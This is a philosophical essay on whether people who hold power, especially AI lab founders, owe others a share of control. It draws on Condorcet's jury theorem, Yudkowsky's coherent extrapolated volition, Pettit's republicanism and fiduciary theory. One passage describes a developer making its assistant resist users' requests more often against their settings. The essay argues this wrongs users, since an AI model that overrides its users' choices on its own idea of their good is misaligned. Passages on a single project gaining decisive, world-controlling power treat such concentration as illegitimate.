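This argument is a reconstruction that draws partly on Kamm and Young, though neither combines the ideas in this way. Some people at AI labs have come close to making it. In a 2016 *New Yorker* profile, Sam Altman, then co-chair of OpenAI, said the company was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board because, if he were outside the project, he would want to know why the people inside it got to decide what happened to him. His reason includes both closeness and stakes, and imagining himself outside the project suggests the role of luck. OpenAI's 2018 charter states that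 its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which resembles the fourth step but does not commit the company to the fifth.

The argument can stand without the premise about luck, which answers one defence the powerful might offer, that they earned the right to decide for everyone. A researcher may have reached an AI lab because she happened to choose the right subject at university in the right year, which undermines that defence. But even if she got there by talent and hard work alone, it's hard to see how being good at building a machine could earn her authority over the people it will affect, as well as her salary and perhaps her colleagues' respect. Similarly, the survivor at the tiller would still owe the others a say if he had won his seat in a rowing contest.

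The equal stakes are more important, but they aren't enough either. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined four men proposing marriage to one woman. Her decision will greatly affect all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. The obvious reply is that she has a special claim over the decision because it is mainly about her own life. The man at the tiller has no comparable claim over where nineteen other people spend the winter. A company's decision about what colour to paint its office is like the marriage, while a decision to release a technology that could put millions of people out of work is more like the lifeboat. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the people near the decision have no right to settle it alone, and their critics and defenders will disagree about that premise.

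The last step is the weakest. A trustee who manages a small child's inheritance acts on the child's behalf without giving her a vote. If the powerful make decisions on others' behalf in the same way, they might owe them only good decisions. But the survivors in the boat are adults who can say which island they prefer and why. Deciding for them without asking needs a justification, such as a storm that leaves no time to talk, and that justification holds only while the storm lasts.

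### Power that people went looking for

Unlike the man who happens to be beside the pond, most people who run AI labs chose their position and worked for years to reach it. In one online discussion, a participant described lab employees' failure to engage seriously with arguments against their work as a stain on their character, but one that most people would share. Another replied that most people don't work at AI labs. On this view, anyone who is clever enough to work out how to gain power, and who pursues it, has a responsibility to use it rightly.

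Choosing the position seems to add to the duty. Someone who competed for power can't complain that the burden is unfair, as someone pushed into it could. The winner may also have kept out a person who would have done the job better. People who seek power usually tell investors, voters or recruits what they will do with it, so they may owe what they promised as well as what anyone in their place would owe.

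The basic duty doesn't depend on whether someone chose to be nearby. A child drowning in a pond has the same claim on a passer-by who came looking for children to rescue as on one who took a wrong turning. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* argues that people have no duty to go where they are likely to meet someone in danger, although a man who deliberately avoids such places has a poor character. Once he meets the victim, he can't escape the duty by walking out of earshot.

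The difference between sought and unsought power also shrinks with time. A woman who inherits a controlling stake in a company at nineteen did nothing to get it. If she still has it at forty, and could have sold it or shared the votes at any point, she has chosen to keep it. She can still say that she never wanted the power, but this excuses her much less than it did when she inherited it.

### The Copenhagen objection

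Any theory that gives special duties to the people nearest a problem risks rewarding people who stay away. Jai Dhyani named this fault in *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015), borrowing the name from the theory in physics that observing a particle changes its state. In the moral version, anyone who notices a problem or gets involved in it is then to blame for it, or at least for not doing more about it. Dhyani thinks this belief is popular and mistaken.

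One of his examples is Homebase, a New York programme for homeless people. In 2010 the city chose applicants at random and tracked those it turned away as a control group. The programme was already helping as many people as it could, so the tracking didn't deprive anyone of help, but the Manhattan borough president told the city to stop making "guinea pigs out of its most vulnerable". Two years later BBH Labs, part of an advertising agency, gave 13 homeless volunteers in Austin wireless hotspots to carry at a festival, and paid them $20 a day plus whatever donations they collected. Scathing editorials criticised BBH Labs, but not the many companies that did nothing for homeless people in Austin that day. Rathi (2026), in *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, sees the same pattern in how people treat entrepreneurs, and quotes Elias Kunnas, who describes a trap that exists wherever action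 creates liability and inaction doesn't.

The objection also counts against Sinclair's view that the duty to help depends on whether someone has engaged with a person's plight. If reading about a famine creates that duty, people have a reason not to read about it.

Defenders of nearness can reply that having a duty to deal with a problem differs from being to blame for it. People would blame the passer-by only for leaving the child in the water, not for her being there. Nearness also needn't make anyone responsible for a whole problem. New York chose which applicants to help, so it owed them a fair method of choosing, and a lottery is fair. On this view, the city did its duty in selecting applicants, and its critics misapplied the idea of nearness.

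The hotspots are a harder case, because it is puzzling how a deal that both sides accept and benefit from could be worse than no deal. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of exploitation, which *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics and the Exploitation Problem* connects to Dhyani's essay. One answer is that a company that makes an offer also sets the terms, and people with few alternatives will accept very little. They can complain about how it divided the gains, but they can't make that complaint against a company that stayed away. The company that stayed away may still have behaved worse overall, since it could have helped and didn't. A reader of Dhyani's essay also worried that firms profiting from cheap homeless labour might lobby for policies that keep people homeless. The same reader doubted how serious this worry was, because it would apply to any kind of labour, and wages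 in many poor countries have kept rising.

Much of what AI labs do falls outside the objection. Dhyani's examples concern people who found a problem and made it slightly better, whereas a company that builds a dangerous system has added to the problem. Defenders of stewardship must address whether it is enough to say that someone else would build it anyway. The objection fits better when an engineer joins a lab to make its models safer and is criticized, while her friend at a bank, who never thinks about AI, is not. If critics blame her for every risk the lab creates, careful people will learn to avoid AI labs. Her position should give her narrower duties, such as reporting test results honestly and refusing to approve what she believes is unsafe. Her friend doesn't have those duties, but he still has whatever general duties come with his money, vote and spare time.

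## The view that the limits of one's own judgement are a reason to share power

If the man at the tiller decides for the other nineteen survivors, he might owe them only a good choice of island. The humility argument is that he can't be confident of making one. He may wrongly believe that the northern island has fresh water, or wrongly value solitude above safety. After a few days of giving orders, he may come to enjoy it and steer for the island where he can keep doing so. The boat may also not survive the landing, and then everyone will have to live with any mistake he has made until spring.

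Each of these weaknesses needs its own remedy. Better information may be enough to correct a mistake about water, but a man with bad values will use those values to decide what to do with the information.

### Mistakes about facts

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem that seems to favour sharing factual decisions widely. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether the others are. Under these conditions, the larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows.

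Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, which is better than any of them would do alone. For an odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the general formula is

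P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of picking *k* people out of *n*. With 11 voters the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes things worse. Eleven of them are right about 25% of the time, and 101 almost never.

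The weak premise is that voters make their mistakes independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, so a witness who lies well will tend to mislead many of them at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the premise "notoriously violated".

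Suppose the evidence is sound in four cases out of five, and each voter is then right 70% of the time. In the fifth case the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right only 20% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time on average, but a large group does much worse than Condorcet's theorem would suggest.

| Voters | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Same evidence, each right 60% of the time on average |
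|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

In the last column even a million voters would be right only 80% of the time, because a large majority is nearly always wrong when the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a similar theorem, which shows that under defensible premises large groups make mistakes but still do better than small ones. They add that their theorem restores the importance of education and discussion, which seem not to matter in Condorcet's. In the example, if the evidence were misleading in one case out of ten instead of one out of five, a large group would be right 90% of the time, which adding voters could not achieve.

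If an AI lab's engineers all rely on the same tests, asking a hundred of them whether a model is safe may tell the lab little more than asking one. The lab might learn more from five outsiders who use different tests.

The theorem also compares a group only with its own members, not with someone who knows more than they do. It takes 17 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time to match one expert who is right 80% of the time. If the voters share their evidence, as in the last column, they will not beat her however many there are. A lab that understands its models better than the public does has a fair case for settling technical questions itself, but its confidence is poor evidence that it has this better understanding.

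There also has to be a correct answer for the voters to find. In *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Whether a model can help someone make a weapon has a correct answer, however people vote, but there may be no correct answer to whether a society should accept more danger in return for more freedom. Even if there is, there is no agreed way to check how often voters get such questions right.

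### Mistakes about values

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* imagines the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and telling it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Their descendants would have been stuck with the result. People today may hold values that will look as bad to later generations, and they can't correct the mistake by consulting those same values.

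The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested a way out. The makers of a superintelligence should not write their own moral principles into it. They should have it work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. He starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but there is a sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition". Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they

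- *knew more*, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes;
- *thought faster*, and so noticed the better plan that another week's thought would have shown them;
- *were more the people they wished they were*, so that if Fred wants to kill a man out of hatred, and would be horrified by this wish once the hatred faded, the wish doesn't count;
- *had grown up farther together*, changing their minds in the company of others and not alone in a padded cell.

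People's wishes would also determine which of their desires the AI took into account, and how it revised the procedure.

The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Almost everybody would presumably want it not to kill them, so it wouldn't, but they would disagree about pizza toppings, so it would leave those alone. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement before steering people towards a particular future than before preventing one. The procedure was only a starting point. If it turned out that people would prefer another procedure, or none, the AI would replace itself or shut down.

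Programmers who feared only that their present values were mistaken could have the machine extrapolate their own volitions and ignore everyone else's. Yudkowsky had several reasons for counting everybody. One is that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more votes than other people. He also asked what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. Telling them to stop being Islamists would be useless, but he could tell them to distrust their present selves and include the whole world. They would want him to do the same, so he should follow this advice himself. Counting everybody also gives people less reason to fight over who builds the machine. In Arbital's example, Alice would struggle to persuade Carol that the AI should carry out Alice's volition and not Bob's, so they may as well agree to include everyone's.

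Of the three reasons, only the advice to the terrorists depends on the possibility of error. The other two would apply even to programmers who knew their values were right.

Yudkowsky added a note to the essay admitting that it had gone out of date within two days, and Arbital's later account calls the proposal far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at an advanced AI. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on rules for superintelligent AI, objects that the proposal is vague about implementation and that people today might not endorse the resulting values. Yudkowsky expected the second problem, and to some extent wanted it. The Greeks would have been appalled by a future without glorious deaths, and they would have been wrong. But people appalled by a result may be unable to tell whether it came from moral progress or from a fault in the machine.

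The proposal also gives living people less control than it first appears to. They have a share of influence over the outcome, but the AI's model of a person can overrule that person. Yudkowsky would not let human beings treat each other this way, because he thought they are too bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of meddling for others' own good. Between humans, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. So a donor to a village who doubts her own values should ask the villagers what they want. Yudkowsky's argument does not support overruling them on the grounds that they would agree with her if they were wiser, which is closer to Carnegie's idea of the rich man as a trustee for the poor.

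### Respect for people with other values

Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that someone with Clippy's power and better goals could treat other people in much the same way. A utilitarian who wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible might also want to use everyone's atoms for that purpose. Carlsmith thinks decent people also differ from Clippy in being "nice", which means they give some weight to what others want just because those people want it.

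He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their money on paperclips and keep neat piles of them in their gardens. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but liberal tolerance requires the neighbours to leave them alone. That tolerance wouldn't protect people who tortured someone in their gardens.

Carlsmith's argument applies even to powerful people who are right. Neighbours who know for certain that paperclips are worthless still have no right to confiscate them. He also asks why Yudkowsky's circle should include only human beings. If people already shared the world with AIs that mattered morally, the reasons for including all of humanity would seem to apply to those AIs too. A rule that excluded AIs because their values would make the future worse would also exclude many human beings, and the programmers could end up including only themselves.

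Tolerance of this kind mostly supports a duty to restrain power, which the neighbours can fulfil by staying on their own side of the fence. It helps less with decisions that unavoidably affect other people, such as whether to release a technology that will change everybody's work. Giving weight to what other people want in those decisions requires at least finding out what they want.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carlsmith said that people live comfortably with many differences in values, but that these differences become more worrying if somebody could seize a "ring of power" over everyone else. This helps explain why the case for sharing power would be stronger the more power someone has. If a shopkeeper has strange values, customers who dislike the shop can go elsewhere. People may not have that option if the owner of the only lab with the most capable AI models has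 equally strange values.

### Power that changes its holder

Carlsmith points out that seeking power can compromise the good values that led someone to seek it, partly because people are biased in their own favour. If experiments confirm this, a founder's good intentions are weak evidence of how she will behave twenty years later.

One writer on AI and effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, describes feeling pulled between two outlooks. On the first, the world has urgent problems and some of the people in charge are dreadful, so a good person who refuses influence may only be protecting her own conscience. Getting things done sometimes means networking, simplifying a message or ruling out other options. On the second, power corrupts, everyone's understanding is limited, and people who want to remake the world usually forget both. Honesty and cooperation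 matter more than winning, and society learns more when many people can try different things.

The writer has moved towards the second outlook. Some people who had sought influence for altruistic reasons didn't use it as they had said they would, and often didn't seem to use it at all. Small lapses that had once seemed excusable were sometimes followed by worse ones. These are one person's impressions. Someone who holds on to her influence without using it may be waiting for a good moment, or she may have come to want it for its own sake. An observer couldn't tell which, and she may not know herself. The writer doesn't conclude that people should simply give power up. The present generation will shape the future whether it wants to or not, so the writer thinks it should try to leave its successors able to choose differently.

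### Decisions that cannot be undone

Suppose a donor's choice has a 10% chance of being a mistake that costs $1 million a year. If she reverses it after one year, the expected loss is $100,000. If it lasts fifty years, the expected loss is $5 million, although she is no more likely to be wrong. A donor can stop paying for a school programme that doesn't work, but a lab that lets the public download a model can't retrieve the copies.

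Carlsmith uses a thought experiment about a genie to show why some people can't wait until they have power to resolve their doubts. Your mother is drowning, and you can either save her or ask the genie what you ought to do. If you ask, the genie may truthfully reply that you should have saved her, but by then she is dead. Similarly, someone who takes over the world to find out whether doing so is right may learn that they have already done wrong.

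The example also counts against too much caution, because stopping to ask kills the mother. Deaths that occur while a committee discusses a new drug are irreversible too. So irreversibility is a reason to share a decision only when waiting does less lasting harm than acting.

Some AI safety researchers try to deal with both dangers by separating an emergency from what follows it. They think a small group may have to stop advanced AI from destroying humanity without everyone's agreement, because no competent worldwide body exists to do it and committees work badly. But they think the group should not settle the future according to its own values, or even its whole generation's, any more than the Romans should have settled it according to theirs. Once the danger has passed there is no hurry, so the group should hand over to a process that lets people's values keep developing.

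The man at the tiller could defend steering alone through a storm in the same way, but he would also be the one to say when the storm had ended. If the survivors accept this defence, they should agree beforehand how long he may steer alone, and somebody else should be able to call a vote.

### Consulting and giving up control

A doctor who doubts her diagnosis can ask a colleague without handing over her patient. People in power might likewise accept the argument so far and conclude that they should take more advice rather than share power.

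This may be enough for questions of fact, provided they follow the advice. Suppose a minister is right 60% of the time and consults 101 independent advisers, whose majority is right 98% of the time. She will match the majority's accuracy if she always does what it recommends, but if she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she will still be right only 60% of the time. She would do better to overrule it only when she knows something the advisers don't, but mistaken people often believe they have such knowledge.

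Advice does less to correct a powerful person's bad values, because she will use those values to judge the advice. And if power has changed her, she may stop asking for it. To guard against these weaknesses, someone else must be able to stop her, whether or not she agrees. This requires her to share control, though the share could be as small as a veto over decisions she can't reverse.

### Choosing whom to share with

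Yudkowsky admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and critics of the plan to hand over power after an emergency reply that no neutral process exists. A commenter on Arbital's article lists several ways of sharing power that people might defend: equally among all living people or all creatures whose wishes anyone could extrapolate, among people in proportion to their present influence, among everyone who has ever lived, or among those who will live in future. The commenter also doubts that equal shares would prevent conflict, since they would take influence away from most of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

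Arbital defends the circle of living people as the simplest one that includes everybody who can now take part in politics. A minority that cared strongly about animals could still use its influence to protect them, so other creatures aren't left out altogether. This is a reason for people to settle on that circle, but it doesn't show that other circles are unjust.

One way of sharing power can be less self-serving than another without being neutral. When two children share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose the first slice. Somebody had to propose this method, but it doesn't favour whoever proposed it. A founder can test a plan for sharing control by asking whether she would accept it from a rival who had her power. A board of her friends would fail this test, while an elected board and one drawn by lot might both pass. She would still have to use her judgement to choose between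 those two, but she would have less room to favour herself.

### When the majority is wrong

Yudkowsky worried that 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%, even after their wishes were extrapolated. Arbital describes a similar case, in which 90% of people would want the right to own and hurt artificial people. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that programmers who wrote rights into the machine to prevent such results would in effect be taking over the world. In his view, they could refuse to start the machine or switch it off before its final launch, but they could not steer it.

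Arbital's later account proposes a more elaborate check. The AI first works out what everyone would want. It then uses the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result, without changing any details. If the result is rejected, the AI repeats the procedure, leaving out any parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the new result is also rejected, the AI shuts down. This returns some power to the people who were supposed to give it up, but much less than if they could choose an outcome instead of only blocking one.

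Human institutions have a simpler protection, which is that people can change their minds. A majority that elects a bad government can vote it out a few years later, having learned something in the meantime. This fails for decisions that can't be undone, so it is reasonable to require more than a bare majority for those, as Yudkowsky's rule about preventing and steering would suggest. But a minority can then block a good decision as easily as a bad one. For example, six of the twenty survivors in the lifeboat could keep everybody at sea if choosing an island required fifteen votes.

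## The view that unaccountable power wrongs people even when it is used well

Suppose the man at the tiller makes no mistakes. He knows where the fresh water is, giving orders hasn't changed him, and he steers for the island the other nineteen would have chosen. The humility argument gives them little reason to complain. Some philosophers think they still have a complaint, because they spent the whole voyage at his mercy.

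### The kindly master

These philosophers call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic. Romans contrasted the free person with the slave, who lived under a *dominus*, or master. Philip Pettit defends a modern version of this idea in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). In remarks published in Persuasion, he said the Romans illustrated the idea with a slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can do almost anything he likes. The Romans still considered him unfree because he had a master.

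Pettit starts from single choices. Someone interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving her about it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. Anyone who can interfere more or less at will dominates her choice. For example, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government might let her say what she wants at election time, but she can speak only because he allows it.

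Nobody can be safe from every kind of interference, so Pettit limits the complaint to what he calls the basic liberties. These are choices that people need in order to flourish in their society and that everyone can have at once, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. People are free if they all have enough security in these choices to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This test depends on whether people have good reason to be afraid, not on whether they are afraid, so a timid citizen may be free and a defiant slave is still unfree.

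### Why sharing benefits is not enough

Someone who held only the capacity principle could approve of a kindly master, provided he used his power to relieve serious harm. The master might give his slaves a doctor, a school and a pension. On Pettit's view, they would be better off but no freer, since he could take it all away at any time. They might become more dependent on him, because they would have more to lose by displeasing him.

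Suppose a company pays every citizen a yearly dividend from its profits. If the directors can stop paying anyone who criticises them, people have a reason to keep quiet. If each citizen has a legal right to the money and can sue for it, that reason disappears, although the sum is the same. The citizens then control part of what the company does, through the courts. So people can share control through a right of appeal, or a law that the company can't change, without everyone having a vote in the boardroom.

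Republican theorists don't dismiss benefits. Pettit points out that a new technology can make hard-earned skills worthless without anyone intending it. Other people, he says, can then exploit the workers' need by getting them to sign contracts that leave them at an employer's mercy. He wants welfare laws to prevent this.

It is harder to say what the view requires of the master himself. A promise to behave well isn't enough, since he could break it. He can free his slaves if the law permits, but if it doesn't, he remains their master however he behaves. Pettit accepts that domination can exist without anyone being to blame, and he addresses the complaint mainly to the state, which can change the law. A master who accepted the complaint would at least limit his power over his slaves as far as he could and campaign to change the law.

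### Standing below another person

Niko Kolodny (2023) thinks people object basically to inferiority, and have a claim that nobody should stand above or below anybody else. On Pettit's account of this view, a person can rank below another because she is under his power, because he has more power than she has over third parties, or because he gets more regard than she does for no good reason. These inequalities matter less when they are brief, limited or easy to escape. Only individuals can be superiors in this sense, so a citizen can't be inferior to a company, though she can be inferior to the people who run it.

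Kolodny's view covers some cases that Pettit's may miss. Suppose the founder of an AI lab can meet the president whenever he likes. The founder may be unable to interfere with a particular teacher's basic liberties, but he has far more influence than she does over the laws they both live under. On Kolodny's view, that inequality in influence alone could place her beneath him.

Pettit objects that inferiority, as Kolodny understands it, depends too much on people's attitudes. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that, on Kolodny's account, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald wished her only good and perhaps regretted having the power. For a republican, her problem remains until the law or the culture changes.

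In *Replies*, Kolodny calls concerns with domination an "unstable amalgam", one part of which is a concern to be insulated from invasion. The example of the kindly master doesn't settle this dispute, because the slave is both under his power and ranked beneath him, and either fact could explain why the arrangement seems wrong. The two explanations differ more in practice. If the head of an AI lab were modest about his position, other people might be less inferior to him, but he would have exactly the same power over them.

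### Whether equals need equal power

Viehoff (2019), in *Power and Equality*, is sympathetic to the argument that because people are equals, they should have equal power over the decisions that bind them, but doubts that either of the usual models of equality supports it.

One model is a society without castes. A doctor on call may park where others can't, and other drivers must get out of her way. A lord's carriage once had the same privileges, but the doctor isn't everyone's superior as the lord was, because everyone's interests, counted equally, justify her privileges. Viehoff thinks unequal power can be justified in the same way. He imagines two nomadic tribes in conflict over hunting grounds. A woman from one tribe happens to meet someone from the other, and they agree on rules. Because such meetings are rare, both tribes follow the rules for years. Her tribe never authorised her and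 its members can't easily leave, yet she hasn't become their superior. So on this model, equal power is only a default that a good enough reason can override.

The other model is friendship. If a husband keeps making the couple's decisions alone, the marriage is worse, even if his judgement is better than his wife's. In this model, equal power matters in itself. But friends owe each other equal power only because they are committed to their friendship, and millions of fellow citizens may have no such commitment. Viehoff thinks the ideal could in principle extend to a whole country, but only if its citizens have something like the right attitudes.

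The founders of an AI lab might say that, like the woman who met the other tribe, they acted for everyone because somebody had to and they happened to be there. If true, this is a good answer to the charge that they have made themselves a higher caste. It answers the republican complaint less well, because the woman made one agreement and then lived under it like everyone else, whereas the founders can keep changing the rules.

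### Companies that make rules

Lazar describes automated systems that determine what people may know and have, which raises the question of who authorised the companies behind them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that these companies already govern, and that the public has never authorised them to through the usual channels. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. An AI system could be safe, accurate and entirely benevolent and still lack legitimacy. Social media companies let far more people publish, but the public still came to question why a handful of firms should decide whose posts got seen.

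Abiri thinks companies can't fully solve this problem with their own procedures. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, may help make Meta's moderation of speech more legitimate, but it can't justify Meta having that power at all. Abiri therefore wants public bodies that people already accept as rule-makers to write or supervise the rules for important AI systems. The rules should come with reasons that ordinary people can follow, and anyone affected by a decision should be able to get an impartial review, though Abiri doesn't claim that law can create trust.

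This claim is about what people believe, so it supports the republican view only indirectly. People can accept a master or distrust officials who are fully accountable to them. Abiri cites research in which Chinese respondents thought policies, including censorship, more legitimate when they took an orderly legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. For Pettit, a government that can censor its citizens at will dominates them, whatever they think of it.

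Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes a narrower argument about developers and the people who use their AI assistants over long periods. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must use her discretion in another person's interests. Lange argues that a developer becomes a fiduciary when it controls matters central to users' welfare, they can't protect themselves, they come to rely on it, and it has undertaken to act for them. It can give this undertaking without a contract, by designing an assistant that seems attentive to the user and invites her trust. Four duties follow:

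- *Loyalty.* The developer must not put its own interests, such as keeping people engaged, ahead of users' interests.
- *Care.* It must find out about harms that it could detect and users could not, such as a slow drift into delusion.
- *Good faith.* It must use its authority for purposes that fit the relationship and what users can reasonably expect.
- *Candour.* It must tell users what they need to know, including when it is about to change the assistant in an important way.

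A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from does wrong even if the investment succeeds. Lange also describes a developer who decides that people would be better off with an assistant that resisted their requests more often. The company announces the change, explains it, and expects to lose business as a result. But some users had set up the assistant to behave differently, and they never authorised the company to act on its own idea of what was good for them. Lange thinks the company wrongs these users even if its idea is correct.

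The developer in this example closely resembles the kindly master, but Lange's remedies mostly restrain developers. They include advance notice, independent review, and separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the features that affect users. He asks for users to take part in major decisions only "where feasible". His argument covers only users, so a translator who has never opened an AI assistant but loses work because of one has no claim under it. OpenAI's statement that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity is therefore much broader than Lange's argument could support.

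### One project ahead of all the others

One writer on AI compares a project that gained a decisive lead over the rest of the world to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enough power to control everyone else. The writer thinks there would be something illegitimate about such a project even if it treated people well, because every country, organisation and person outside it would suddenly lose power. A large coalition of nations would be better, but it would still need its citizens' consent, which would be hard to get if AI were advancing very fast.

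The complaint must be about more than other people having a smaller share of power, because the writer accepts that people may legitimately gain influence by persuading others or selling them things. A company that sells a better telephone takes business from its rivals, but they can still sue it, lobby against it or build a better telephone themselves. A project with a decisive lead might be able to ignore anything others did. Like the slave of a kindly master, they would then have no protection except the project's good behaviour.

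The essay is deliberately one-sided. Its writer grants that a single project may be inevitable, or even the best option, since competing developers may find it harder to agree on safety. In that case, the writer would place more trust in people who went ahead while admitting that it was in some way wrong. Three projects would spread the power, though they might collude. A single project could license its model to many companies, but it would remain a single point of control, and people would have to watch closely that it kept licensing to all those companies on equal terms.

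### Whether every large advantage dominates

Kolodny and other critics of republicanism object that if the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, nobody can ever be free, because a person's neighbours could always band together and drive her out of town. Pettit replies that people who might form a group able to interfere are not yet such a group. Suppose a black man walks into a café full of racists. They all share the same hostility, but they don't dominate him until each of them knows that the others would back up anyone who abused him.

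This has the odd result that a man could lose his freedom when two strangers exchange a glance. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, prefers Dorothea Gädeke's account, on which someone who can interfere with another person dominates them only if that ability rests on a lasting, structural inequality of power. The racists in the café might then dominate the newcomer because of how their society treats black people, while a passer-by who could punch him would not. Kolodny answers that an account like this is really about inferiority.

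The puzzle matters less for an AI lab, which is already organised and knows roughly what it can do. A lab with the world's best model for predicting the shapes of proteins has a large advantage but may dominate nobody. But if every hospital in a country comes to depend on the lab's model, and the lab can cut off any hospital whose director criticises it, the lab dominates the hospitals' staff. Many cases fall in between, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people generally accept that domination comes in degrees. Pettit says the law isn't the only possible check, since the fear of disgrace is sometimes enough to restrain the rich.

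### Whether markets, exit or law can supply the control

A tenant who could rent an equally good flat tomorrow has little to fear from her landlord. Viehoff agrees with Kolodny that the chance to leave often explains why people mind unequal power less in a church or a job than in a state. If users can switch to another AI model, perhaps nobody needs to give them a share of control over the one they use now.

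Being able to leave protects users less than it protects the tenant. Lange points out that users can't see how the developer trains or monitors the assistant, so they may not know that they have a reason to leave. They may also have spent months building a shared history with it. After an unannounced update changed how one companion app behaved, the share of posts about mental health in its online community rose roughly fivefold, according to a study he cites. Leaving the app wouldn't have brought back the companion its users had lost. Competition for customers also does little for people who aren't customers. A man whose bank uses a model to decide on his loan can't escape the model's influence by cancelling a subscription.

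Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which protect people just by being there, even people who have never heard of them. If the law makes a company treat like cases alike, give reasons and hear appeals, the company can be very powerful without being able to use its power at will. So the republican view doesn't require every powerful company to put its decisions to a vote. But somebody outside the company must be able to enforce the limits, and the public must have some control over whoever sets them. If a president could impose and lift the limits at will, people would be subject to the president's unchecked power instead of the company's.

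### Whether the majority becomes the new master

Suppose the survivors in the lifeboat take the tiller from the one man and decide everything by vote. Every day, eleven of them vote to make the same unpopular passenger bail out the water. He has a vote, but he is still at their mercy. Kolodny raises this problem for republicans on a larger scale. He argues that if the people together are strong enough to check the state, they can also harm any one citizen, if only by letting the state do it.

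Pettit replies that the people can be a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting in elections and challenging officials in court. They need not be a group that can make any plan it likes. Following the rules of the road lets drivers avoid collisions together, but it doesn't let them attack cyclists together, because they have no plan for doing so. Pettit also proposes a test. If the government decides to build a prison near a woman's home, she should have good reason to think that this was just tough luck, and that a properly working system would have made the same decision even if nobody in authority had wished her ill. The passenger who bails every day has no reason to think this, though he might if the survivors had drawn lots.

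This is a good reply where general rules, divided powers and independent courts limit what a majority can do. It is weaker where the same majority wins every election and its leaders choose the judges, because the majority can then carry out a plan against a minority through its officials. Pettit concedes that a people might also use its democratic powers to change the constitution in a way that opens the way to persecution, but he says this would make domination possible but not actual. That distinction may not reassure a minority that expects to lose the next constitutional vote. Kolodny's standard doesn't obviously protect such a minority any better. As Pettit reports it, Kolodny's formal test for equal influence is whether two people's votes would be equally likely to decide the outcome if every pattern of other votes were equally likely. A system could pass this test even if a permanent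 minority lost every vote.

An AI lab that wanted to stop dominating its users would have to do more than let them vote on its model's rules, because a majority might vote to stop the model from discussing a minority's religion. The lab would also need some rules that a majority couldn't change, and it would have to let people who lost a vote appeal to a body that neither the lab nor the majority controlled.

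## The view that the powerful should keep power and use it well

Defenders of stewardship agree that power brings duties, but they think the main duty is to use it well. Suppose a surgeon is far better than her colleagues at a difficult operation. She owes it to her patients to use her skill, and she has no duty to let her colleagues operate instead. If she did so out of modesty, patients could die. On this view, anyone asked to share a large power should consider how sharing it would affect the people who depend on it.

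### Power that goes to the competent

The economist Magnus Henrekson, in *In Defense of Good Power*, argues that people are wrong to think of power mainly as coercion. Groups tend to give influence to whoever they expect to make the best decisions for the group, and to respect that person in return. Henrekson calls this "good power" and thinks it matters most in complex work that is hard to standardise, such as teaching and nursing, where people need wide discretion and should answer personally for the results. He argues that if a quota or formula puts someone less able in charge, the group gets worse decisions and its members become less loyal to it.

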